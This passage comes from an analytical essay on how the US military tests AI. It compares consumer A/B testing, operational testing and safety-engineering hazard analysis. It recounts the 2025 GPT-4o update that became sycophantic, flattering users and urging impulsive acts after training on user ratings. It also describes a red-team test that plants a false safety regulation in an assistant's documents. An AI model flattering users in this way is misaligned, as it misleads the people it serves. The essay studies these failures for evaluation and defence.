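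The best-known part of the strategy is the 30-day rule. Hegseth directed CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule requires the department to be able to deploy a new model that quickly, not to put every new model into service.

Much of the rest resembles how a software company manages its products. Teams are to give operators AI, collect their feedback "within days not years" and send out updates. CDAO must rank projects by speed and impact, and measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Those measures will largely decide which systems keep their funding. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that measures of deployment speed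 would become the benchmarks for programmes across the department.

Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements, but not those Congress has written into law. The seven priority projects range from GenAI.mil, an office assistant, to AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Hegseth wanted speed measures for all seven, which would not distinguish time saved on the office assistant from time saved on the strike agents.

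President Trump followed in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and gave them 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, attribute a one-month mandate to this memorandum as well, and argue that such a deadline leaves less time for evaluation. The memorandum's published text contains no such deadline; the 30-day figure comes from the January strategy.

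The memorandum has more about testing than the strategy does. It requires agencies to test and evaluate the AI they adopt, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard test methods for review. It also required officials to draw up a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

One requirement conflicts with consumer practice. The White House wants agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Consumer companies change their models when they like. For example, OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

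So far, practice has lagged behind the directives. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported OpenAI's forecast in June. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported ChatGPT's arrival on 31 August, nearly nine months after the platform opened. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the platform, so this delay is weak evidence about the 30-day target. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the priority projects.

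### Where industry was ahead

In 2023 the National Academies' committee compared how successful companies develop and test AI with how the Air Force did. The companies were ahead on data, infrastructure and continuous testing. In its April 2026 AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) promised to close several of these gaps, so the table lists its plans beside the comparison.

| | Companies, 2023 | Air Force, 2023 | Air Force plans, 2026 |
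|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Central, well organised and easy to turn into training sets | Heavy spending on access, but little rigour in creating and tracking datasets | Data ready for AI use, under common rules |
| Infrastructure | Secure systems that produce models much as a factory produces goods | Ad hoc and inconsistent | Shared, accredited pipelines for building, testing and deploying models |
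| Requirements | Built around a use and divided into parts that testers can check | Lists of functions | Central collection of the service's AI requirements |
| Simulation | Large-scale | Ad hoc and hard to expand | Tools that generate synthetic data |
| After release | Continuous monitoring and development, with data from a fleet in use | A process poorly suited to models that need regular retraining | Faster and continuous software updates |

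The committee heard from defence contractors and from the self-driving car safety team at NVIDIA, which also sells the computers that such work requires. These are not typical makers of consumer apps. The NVIDIA team described a process that starts with what the product must do, works out the risks, and then tests in simulation and on the road. Carmakers know their products can kill people, so the comparison is good evidence for copying industry's data systems and simulators, but much weaker evidence for releasing a product early and seeing what happens.

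Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with software that finds objects in aerial images. One contractor built a system that tested suppliers' models on images the suppliers had never seen, which cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. With such a system, a programme could compare ten versions of a launcher detector in a day.

Those hours covered only the accuracy of a model in isolation. The National Academies found that the tools focused heavily on image recognition and did not yet address whole systems. The committee expected later updates to need less testing than a first release, but it agreed with the operational test office that any system capable of lethal effects should have a short operational test before each substantial update, possibly in a simulator.

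In 2023 the operational test office had issued no department-wide guidance on testing AI, but testers now have the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook. GenAI.mil has since given the department a large group of users to learn from. The Air Force also now has a strategy that warns against leaving AI to the IT department, because useful systems depend on people who understand the work. The strategy is still mostly a statement of intent, and the plan for carrying it out has not yet appeared.

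Commercial tools for updating models often assume a fast, constant connection to a data centre. The committee pointed out that many forward units will not have one, especially in a crisis, and that nobody in those units had the training to monitor or retrain a model. The Department of the Air Force says it will support AI in places with poor or no connections. Until it does, units at the front will lack the quick feedback and repair that make consumer testing attractive.

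### The update that users liked

The most common objection is that measuring how users respond can reward the wrong thing. The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

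OpenAI later traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems. The A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease, and released the model.

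A bigger A/B test, even one with 163,000 people in each group, would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. More users reduce the effect of chance, but the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Ratings had also helped to train the update, so the test repeated a bias that the training had introduced.

Supporters of consumer testing can take some comfort from how quickly OpenAI found and fixed the problem, a speed few military programmes could match. Every check before release had let the update through, but ordinary use exposed the problem within days, and it was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

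OpenAI kept its A/B tests but gave them less weight in release decisions. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each release, and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial stage that users could join to give direct feedback. It said that spot checks by experts should count for more in the final decision.

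Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. This gives the testers slightly too much credit, since they were experts in designing models and couldn't say what was wrong. A psychiatrist who had seen patients encouraged in their delusions might have recognised the danger faster and asked for a test months earlier. OpenAI said afterwards that it had not fully appreciated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

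The same thing could easily happen in a headquarters. A planning assistant that praises every commander's plan would probably earn good ratings and heavy use, and under the January strategy heavy use helps a system keep its funding. The strategy also calls for measures of mission impact, which could correct for this, but someone who understands planning would have to design them. One such measure could be how often the assistant points out a fuel shortage the staff missed.

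Rollback is also less useful when the harm is permanent. If a bad update to a targeting system stayed in service for three days, restoring the old version would not undo the strikes made in that time. A unit without a connection might keep using the faulty version after everyone else had stopped.

Developers could get some of the benefits without that risk by running a new launcher detector on live images beside the old one, without showing anyone its alerts. As with the self-driving cars, they would save each case where the two detectors gave different results, and an imagery analyst would review the images to decide which was right. This would test the new detector in real weather and traffic without anyone acting on its mistakes. The developers still wouldn't know how operators respond to its alerts.

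## The case for operational testing with real users in realistic conditions

Operational testers mainly want to find out how operators respond to a system. They believe what matters most is whether the people who will use it can do their mission with it while an enemy tries to stop them, and that only a designed test can show this.

The launcher detector shows how a setting that finds more launchers in the laboratory can lead analysts to confirm far fewer in the field. At its original setting, the detector raised 5,090 alerts and found 95 launchers. At the stricter setting, it raised about 580 and found 80. Suppose the launchers move every six hours, and the unit has five analysts who can each check 30 alerts an hour. Together they can check 900 alerts before the launchers move. At the original setting, if they check alerts in no particular order, they will confirm about 17 launchers. At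 the stricter setting, they will finish the list in under four hours and confirm all 80.

This sum is easy once you know how often launchers move and how fast analysts work, but both may change. The analysts may slow down after the first hour, and they may dismiss some real launchers along with the false ones. The enemy may notice the surveillance flights and start moving its launchers more often. Testers learn these things by watching analysts do the job against somebody who plays the enemy.

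The detector needs a designed test, in which testers decide in advance which conditions to vary, what counts as success and what to compare the results with. If it is simply lent to a unit on exercise and the unit finds 60 launchers, nobody can tell whether the detector helped, the analysts were unusually good or the weather was clear. Use in war also lacks this comparison, and serious harm could occur before anyone learns that operators ignore the alerts.

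### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the general rules for operational testing and defines the qualities that testers must assess. Three of these apply to almost everything, and a fourth, lethality, applies to weapons.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so it depends on both the unit and its equipment. For the document assistant, testers would ask whether the supply company put the fuel in a safe place on time. The unit has to do this in conditions that are contested (an enemy interferes), congested (other military and civilian systems crowd the airwaves) and constrained (regulations limit which frequencies or airspace it may use).

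Operational suitability is the degree to which people can put a system into the field and keep it working there. The department's considerations include reliability, maintenance, safety, training, manpower and documentation. An assistant that gives excellent answers could still be unsuitable if its files need updating every week and the company has nobody to do it.

Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can survive an attack and resume the mission. The assistant is more likely to be attacked through the network than physically. If an intruder alters a regulation in the collection, testers want to know whether anyone notices, how long the repair takes and whether sergeants can find the rule some other way in the meantime. A unit that no longer knows how to find rules in the manuals would do badly on survivability, even if it had scored well on effectiveness.

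### What the Pentagon requires

Under the general instruction, testers must use the version of the system that units will receive, or one very like it, with trained operators and realistic threats. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would have in real operations, so an engineer can't sit beside the sergeant and rephrase her question. Major weapons programmes need an initial operational test to support the decision on full-rate production, and software programmes need one to support the decision to field the product fully.

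The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems also has rules for four data sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it with the second, and share the third with the testers so that both groups measure the trained model in the same way. The developers never see the fourth, the independent test set. It must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and it may contain erroneous inputs. For the launcher detector, it might include images from a region and season missing from the training data, and some from a camera with a cracked lens.

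Testers also have to assess how well users can predict what the system will do, whether they notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether they react in time to prevent harm. The manual provides for physiological measurements of operators. Other testers attack the system by corrupting its data, crafting inputs that fool the model or extracting information from it. Before the system is fielded, the programme manager must decide which later changes will require another test. Testers must also help to detect data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters.

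The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook gives nonbinding advice on developmental testing. It concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project at the start, check that they can test each requirement, and use early results to shape how units will employ the system. For example, if early trials show that the assistant invents distances, the Army could require sergeants to open the cited paragraph before they move any fuel, and the operational test would then include that step. The guidebook doesn't address conventional software that follows rules people wrote, because standard software testing already covers it.

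The guidebook also covers the 2024 test frameworks from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. These divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration with the rest of the system, its fit with the people who use it, and operational performance. CDAO's role in testing is to issue guidance and best practice, so a programme can ignore the frameworks without breaking a rule, but skipping an operational test does break one.

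### Which rules still apply

The Pentagon's test rules have remained in place despite a change in presidential policy. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the June presidential memorandum rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the associated guidance, but the test rules are based on federal law and the department's own directives. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still included the AI manual with its original date and no recorded change. A month earlier, DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a record of defence acquisition policy, listed no replacement for the general instruction or the AI guidebook. It also recorded that in January the department had replaced its system for setting joint requirements, so some of the procedures mentioned in the instruction are out of date.

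The Department of Defense (2025) has also published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems. In May 2026, the department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* described the methods and tools as "still emerging."

The manual excludes generative AI, but the general instruction doesn't. If the Army buys the document assistant through the normal acquisition system, an independent tester still has to test it with trained users and realistic threats. The testers would have to work out their own procedure, because there is no official one for language models.

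Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The American manual is mainly for testers and programme managers, but JSP 936 covers the whole life of a system and treats testing as one way to meet the ministry's ethical principles. It also provides for senior officers who answer for responsible AI in their own parts of the ministry, a post the American manual doesn't create. This approach may catch a badly chosen use of AI before anyone builds the system. The American manual is more useful for planning an imminent trial, because it spells out the datasets and what to measure.

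Programmes don't always follow official guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after fielding, although monitoring is among the tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo. Four said their requirements did not align with those tenets. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen probably hasn't budgeted for it.

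### A test for the document assistant

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) offers the most practical starting point for the missing procedure. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, assumes a system much like the assistant. She lists the factors likely to affect the results and suggests levels, or values to test, for each. For example, the time available could be "typical" or "less than typical".

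The test below uses five of her factors. It should show whether supply soldiers find the right storage rule more often with the assistant than without it, and under which conditions the assistant misleads them.

| Factor | Levels | What a domain expert has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Help available | The assistant, or the tools soldiers use now | What soldiers really do today, including whom they phone |
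| Experience | Under one year in the job, or over eight | Who would do this work in wartime |
| Time | 10 minutes, or 4 | How long a loaded convoy can wait |
| Wording of the request | Plain English, or unit shorthand | Which shorthand soldiers really use |
| Documents | One clear current rule; an obsolete edition also in the files; two current documents that conflict; no answer in the files | Which editions are dangerous to confuse, which document prevails, and whether the files truly contain no answer |

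These levels give 64 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4). O'Brien warns that adding factors soon makes a test infeasible. She also suggests five file types and four grades of machine readability, from clean digital text to poor scans, and adding these two factors would raise the total to 1,280. An expert who knows that units mostly work from clean digital manuals can leave both out, or check them by machine.

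Ammunition and fuel specialists write 32 questions, eight for each state of the documents. They write new ones because a model may have been trained on the questions and answers in a public benchmark. For each question, they record the correct action and the errors that could kill somebody. Where two documents conflict, the correct action may be to follow the one with more authority, such as a regulation over a manual. Where the documents don't contain the answer, the correct action is to say so and ask the safety officer.

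The specialists put each question on two cards, one in plain English and one in shorthand. O'Brien gives the example of "A reg", which can be short for "a regulation" but also slang for a law, policy or memo. A software engineer would probably invent abbreviations that no sergeant uses.

The test needs 32 soldiers from ordinary supply companies, 16 newcomers and 16 with long experience. They first get the same training on the assistant that other units will get. Each soldier then answers all 32 questions over two days, half with the assistant and half without. Half of the soldiers use the assistant on the first day and half on the second, so that practice and tiredness don't bias the comparison.

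The testers rotate the conditions so that every question appears equally often with and without the assistant, with long and short time limits, and in both kinds of wording. This gives 1,024 attempts, 16 for each combination. A soldier who used all the time allowed would spend under four hours answering questions.

Soldiers type their own questions into the assistant, because a bad question is one thing that can go wrong. The testers record the questions and tag them afterwards for spelling mistakes, missing context or false assumptions. The network is as slow as it would be at a forward base.

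Testers often score an answer as right or wrong. O'Brien points out that the usual statistics for such scores require the trials to be independent and interchangeable. To keep the attempts comparable, the testers therefore clear the assistant's conversation before each question, since an earlier answer could influence the next. They also have the specialists check that the two versions of each card are equally complete, and they use the same model, documents and software on both days.

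Specialists score what the soldier decides to do, without knowing whether the soldier had the assistant. They rate each action as right, dangerous or a harmless failure, such as running out of time and moving nothing. The testers use the assistant's answer as supporting evidence, and also record how long each decision took and how hard the soldier found it.

Suppose the test produced the following results. They are invented, but they show what the design can reveal.

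| State of the documents | Right without assistant | Right with assistant | Dangerous without assistant | Dangerous with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear current rule | 96 of 128 | 120 of 128 | 8 | 5 |
| Obsolete edition also in the files | 90 of 128 | 96 of 128 | 20 | 28 |
| Two documents conflict | 77 of 128 | 72 of 128 | 26 | 41 |
| No answer in the files | 90 of 128 | 58 of 128 | 20 | 63 |
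| All questions | 353 of 512 | 346 of 512 | 74 | 137 |

The assistant looks useless and dangerous in the bottom row, which reflects the testers' choice of equal numbers of each kind of question. Real work has a different mix. If nine questions in ten have a clear current rule and the rest divide equally among the other three kinds, soldiers would be right about 90% of the time with the assistant, against 74% without it. They would make dangerous errors about 7% of the time either way.

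If a new fuel reached the units before the manuals covered it, and half of the questions had no answer in the files, soldiers with the assistant would make dangerous errors about 27% of the time, against 11% without it. Someone who knows the supply system has to say how common each kind of question is and when that might change. The developer also has an obvious fault to fix, because the assistant gives an answer when it should report that it has none.

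MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new Pentagon guidance on contracts for language models. The guidance calls for models that acknowledge uncertainty, among other things. Testers can check for this directly by asking questions that the files don't answer.

Some of O'Brien's suggested tests don't need soldiers, and the developer can run them automatically beforehand. One is to ask the same question with and without a spelling mistake. Another is to include a false statement in the question and see whether the model corrects it or goes along with the user. A third is to reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. Testers can also repeat a question many times. The replies can differ in wording without harm, but they shouldn't switch between the right distance and a wrong one.

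O'Brien also recommends asking questions in both directions, because a model trained on "A is B" may fail when asked what B is. This problem concerns facts learned in training, so it may matter less when the software gives the model the right passage. However, the search step could still miss that passage when the question is reversed.

After the question trials, the supply company uses the assistant to lay out a field depot over several days, with empty fuel cans and dummy ammunition. A team playing the enemy slips a false regulation with a shortened safety distance into the assistant's document collection and later cuts the network for several hours. Testers record where the company puts the fuel, how long the false regulation goes unnoticed, and whether the company keeps working without the network. An ammunition specialist has to choose the false distance, because an absurd one would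 be noticed too easily and a nearly correct one would not make the depot unsafe.

The depot exercise happens only once, so it can expose a serious fault but can't show how often that fault would occur. The 1,024 attempts can show how often faults occur, but they don't include users who have spent three nights in the rain.

### Consumer and defence testing compared

The table sets this kind of test beside the consumer methods of release, measurement and repair.

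| | Consumer product | Defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn which version people prefer or use more | Learn whether a unit can do its mission |
| Users | A random share of the public | Trained troops from the kind of unit that will use the system |
| Number of trials | Often hundreds of thousands | From a handful of missions to a thousand or so short tasks |
| Adversary | Fraudsters and pranksters, who turn up uninvited | A hostile state, which testers have to imitate |
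| Secrecy of data | The company can usually study its own records | Testers may need clearance, and must hide test data from the developer |
| Connectivity | Fast and nearly constant | Slow, jammed or absent |
| Reversibility of errors | Usually an apology, a refund or a rollback | Sometimes none, as after a strike on the wrong target |
| Updates | Whenever the company likes | With government approval, and late for units without a connection |
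| Who may stop release | The company's own managers | The official who accepts the risk, informed by independent testers |

Some of these differences depend on the system. GenAI.mil has enough users for an A/B test on everyday questions, but not on rare and dangerous ones, such as how to store fuel.

Consumer companies have an advantage in testing against adversaries because criminals attack their products every day, and the companies learn from each attempt. A military tester has to guess what a foreign intelligence service would do, and that service has good reason to keep its best methods for a war. Intelligence specialists can improve that guess, but a test against last year's decoys may still make a system seem more reliable than it is.

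The last row overstates how strict defence testing is. The operational test office can report that a system doesn't work, but a senior official may still decide to field it. There can be good reasons to do so, such as when a unit is under attack and has nothing better to use.

### Aircraft change slowly and models don't

Critics object that this approach was developed for aircraft and ships. A manufacturer settles on a design, which then goes through developmental testing and operational testing in turn. This takes years, but the results stay useful because an aircraft flies for decades. Supporters of consumer testing point out that a language model may be out of date before the testers finish their report. The separate phases also delay the most useful findings, because operators discover the awkward faults last, when they are most expensive to fix.

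Official policy has moved towards the critics' position. Hegseth called for "continuous test and evaluation" in the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, under a software instruction that took effect in September, the department is to favour a steady flow of work over traditional development phases and connect operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build and deliver software.

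GAO auditors reached a similar conclusion about weapons in general. They compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the rules for software and urgent purchases include some of these practices, but the rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely don't. The Pentagon accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have made the Navy include continuing user input in its test plans.

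Operational testers reply that the critics are objecting to a final test, which is only one form of operational testing. The 2024 instruction already lets operational testers study early designs, use data from the contractor's trials and try prototypes with troops. It also requires follow-on tests after fielding when the system, the mission or the threat changes, and more frequent ones for AI. The AI manual requires operational testing to keep pace with model development. Operational testers can therefore work alongside developers from the first month if a programme invites them and pays for their time.

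They can also point out that much of the work on a good test can be reused. O'Brien advises holding a system fixed during one test, then repeating the test as updates arrive. For the assistant, the slow part is writing 32 sound questions and agreeing on the answers. After that, two days of trials produce 1,024 decisions, which one specialist could score in about 34 hours at two minutes each. The Army could plausibly have results within three weeks of receiving a new model, inside Hegseth's 30-day target for being able to deploy one. The specialists would have to replace any questions that leaked to the developer or began circulating among soldiers.

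This reply is convincing for a single assistant. Repeating the trial for a new model every month would take 768 days of soldiers' time a year, which an army can spare for a tool with a million users. Doing so for 300 AI projects would take more than 230,000 days a year. Most updates will therefore get only the machine-run checks, and somebody has to decide which updates are dangerous enough to need a trial with soldiers.

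## The case for starting from hazards, as safety engineers do

Safety engineers would choose which updates need a trial by asking what harm the changed part could do. If an update only rewords the document assistant's greeting, a quick check is enough. An update that changes how the assistant chooses between two editions of an ammunition manual needs a trial, even if the assistant's benchmark scores stay the same.

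More broadly, they argue that testing cannot show that a system is safe unless somebody has first worked out how it could harm people and how often people will tolerate that harm. Suppose a self-driving truck detects 99.9% of the people who step in front of it. That may be acceptable on a desert road where someone steps out twice a year. In a busy depot, the same truck could kill several people a year with the same test score.

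### From hazard to evidence

The US armed forces have a standard procedure for this, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), which has eight elements. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risks, look for ways to reduce them, make the changes and check that they worked. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the team keeps managing it for as long as the system is in use.

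As an invented example, take 50 driverless trucks that carry fuel and ammunition around Army depots. The function to analyse is stopping for people.

The main hazard is that a truck keeps moving towards somebody in its path. This differs from a detection error, because missing a person behind a fence harms nobody, and a truck with a perfect detector can still hit someone if its brakes fail. Engineers also ask what happens if the truck brakes when it doesn't need to. It might brake hard for a shadow, and the fuel tanker behind might run into it.

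The next step is to identify the causes. A fault tree works back from the accident to its possible causes, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the ways each part can fail. Together they might identify a dusty lens, a frozen video feed, worn brakes and a set of training images with nobody in a rain poncho. A depot foreman would add that soldiers crouch behind trailers to connect hoses and walk backwards while guiding forklifts. These soldiers look least like the pedestrians in a commercial data set and are the least likely to get out of the way in time.

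A death puts the hazard in the worst of the standard's four severity categories, "catastrophic". To estimate the likelihood, suppose people get in the way of the trucks 200 times a day, or 50,000 times in a working year. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 will miss 50 of them. Most of those people get out of the way, but if one in ten dies, the trucks kill five people a year. That is a high risk, which only the service's top acquisition official may accept.

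Estimates like this are unreliable for software, because past failures are a poor guide to whether a new function will fail. The standard therefore also requires engineers to consider how much control the software has. According to slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, the team assigns the software a control category and combines it with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing the team must do.

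If nobody can step in before a truck hits someone, the truck's software belongs in the most autonomous category. Because the hazard could also kill someone, the software gets an index of 1, the strictest. The team has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If it skips this work, the hazard counts as a high risk, even if the trucks have driven well.

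The standard also ranks possible design changes. The best is to remove the hazard, for example by fencing off the route. If that is impractical, the team could lower the speed limit from 30 to 10 kilometres an hour, which cuts the braking distance to about a ninth. The next best option is a second way of detecting people, then a warning horn, and finally training and high-visibility vests. A developer hired to improve the detector would probably start by collecting more images, but a fence might be cheaper and would protect people the detector still misses.

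Testers then use the list of causes to decide what to try. They put a dummy in a poncho behind a trailer, dirty the lens and freeze the video feed. The results go into a safety case, an assurance file that deals only with safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, tie a safety case to a specific use in a defined environment, so one written for fenced depots would not cover the same trucks on a public road.

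### How safe is safe enough

Five deaths a year is too many, but somebody has to decide what would be acceptable. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that society must decide this before anyone can say whether an AI system is safe, and that the companies building the system should not make the decision.

Khlaaf and Myers West rely on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

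If 500 people work in the depots, Starr's limit allows 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years. He had in mind the risk to the public from power stations, so the Army might choose another limit. Once it has chosen one, the team can calculate how often the trucks may miss a person. Under Starr's limit, if one miss in ten is fatal, the trucks can miss at most one person every two years, which is one in 100,000 encounters, but the detector alone misses 100 times as many.

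### Standards written for ordinary software

An engineer can read a brake controller's code and follow what it does in each case, but a neural network's code shows little about how the network will behave, because that depends on millions of numbers learned from data. According to a 2023 briefing published by the NDIA, the military standard had no guidance on AI and was under revision. The National Academies reported that the draft of the next edition, 882F, included an "AI criticality index" to set the amount of assurance work.

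The old edition is still in use. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 amendment as current, and a Department of the Air Force safety supplement issued in May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites 882E. Some offices have started to adapt the standard themselves. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the work of an Army aviation safety office that has to clear new software quickly with limited resources.

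The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The National Academies advised the Air Force to use the draft as a starting point. The version published in 2024 sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are enough for the third. A neural network that recognises people does not belong in the first class, so its developers have to build protection around it. The report only gives guidance, and its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

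An Army truck built on a commercial chassis may also come with safety evidence prepared under ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) explains how military engineers can reuse that evidence, but the risk levels in ISO 26262 don't correspond directly to those in MIL-STD-882E, the military standard. The depot team could reuse the manufacturer's brake analysis but would still have to assign its own risk rating.

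### A neural network, a rule and an arbiter

NVIDIA's self-driving car team told the National Academies' committee that it builds such protection by breaking requirements into parts small enough to test. It does this because it assumes that AI will always have some way to fail and that no known formal method can prove a neural network correct. For the depot truck, "don't hit anyone" could become four tasks: detect an object, estimate its distance, predict where it will go and brake in time. Testers can check the estimated distance with a tape measure.

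The neural network can still fail at its own part. Adding a second network may not help, because both may make the same mistake, and the committee reported that no known technology could analyse such shared failures. NVIDIA's design instead uses a fallback like the document assistant's. It pairs the network with rule-based software, and an arbiter chooses between them according to the risk.

In the depot truck, the neural network would detect people in camera images and predict where they will walk. The rule-based channel would use a laser scanner and output "stop" for any solid object within braking distance. It can't tell a soldier from a crate, but it would stop the truck for both. The arbiter stops the truck if either channel outputs "stop". Each channel can output only "stop" or "go", so engineers can test all four combinations.

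This arbiter reduces misses but increases false stops. The truck hits a person only if both channels miss, but either channel can stop it needlessly. If each channel makes one false stop in 1,000 trips, the truck will make about two, and the tanker behind could run into it each time.

A stationary truck is usually safe, so the arbiter can follow a simple rule. A weapon that defends a base against drones has no such safe default. Firing may kill the crew of a friendly helicopter, and holding fire may let a drone through. As with the launcher detector's threshold, the right choice depends on the mission.

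According to the committee, NVIDIA engineers also check the software tools used to build a network for bugs and user errors that could make the network dangerous. They test the car by simulating it, driving it, and replaying recorded data, sometimes with 3D models added. The Army could use such models to place a crouching soldier in a recorded depot scene without endangering anyone.

### When both channels fail together

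If each channel misses one person in 1,000, the truck will miss one in a million, provided the two channels fail independently. More generally, according to NVIDIA, two channels that each have a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ can together achieve 10⁻²ⁿ, but only if they are sufficiently diverse and independent.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes both channels fail. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures are of this kind. The figure is only an illustration, but the result is very sensitive to it.

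- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000009, or about 0.1 in 100,000.
- Total: about 5.1 in 100,000, or 51 times the rate for independent channels.

If the channels failed independently, the trucks would kill one person every 200 years. If the channels shared 5% of their failures, the trucks would kill one every four years, five times the limit the Army took from Starr. Reducing the failures unique to each channel would hardly help, since they contribute so little to the total. To meet the limit, the team has to bring the proportion of shared failures below about 1%.

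Some shared causes are physical, such as a dust storm or a power supply that serves both sensors. Others come from the people who wrote the specification. If they assume that people stand upright, a mistake the foreman could have corrected, one engineer may train the network on images of standing people while another sets the laser scanner to ignore anything less than a metre high. Both channels will then miss the soldier crouching behind the trailer, even though they use different sensors and software.

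### What the designers of self-driving cars missed

A hazard analysis covers only the hazards that the people doing it think of. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026) gives evidence of how much they can miss. In it, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four categories.

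| Type of crash | Share | Expected by designers? |
|---|---|---|
| Car possibly braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% | No |
| Car responded badly to something unexpected that another road user did | 33% | No |
| Car missed a real obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| Car saw the scene correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

By Cummings's account, designers had anticipated the kinds of failure behind only 17% of the crashes. The largest category, false detections, is partly guesswork, because she infers them from cars being hit from behind, and some of the drivers behind may have been following too closely. But only about 30% of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions, so careless followers probably don't explain the whole category.

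In San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash. An analyst could have identified this situation by asking when pulling over would be dangerous, but apparently nobody had provided for it.

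Cummings concludes that developers need physical test ranges as well as simulators, because a simulator may leave out failures nobody foresaw. This supports part of the operational testers' argument. Hazard analysts can reply that they never meant their analysis to replace trials, and that the standard requires them to revise it when new hazards appear.

### Weapons and targeting

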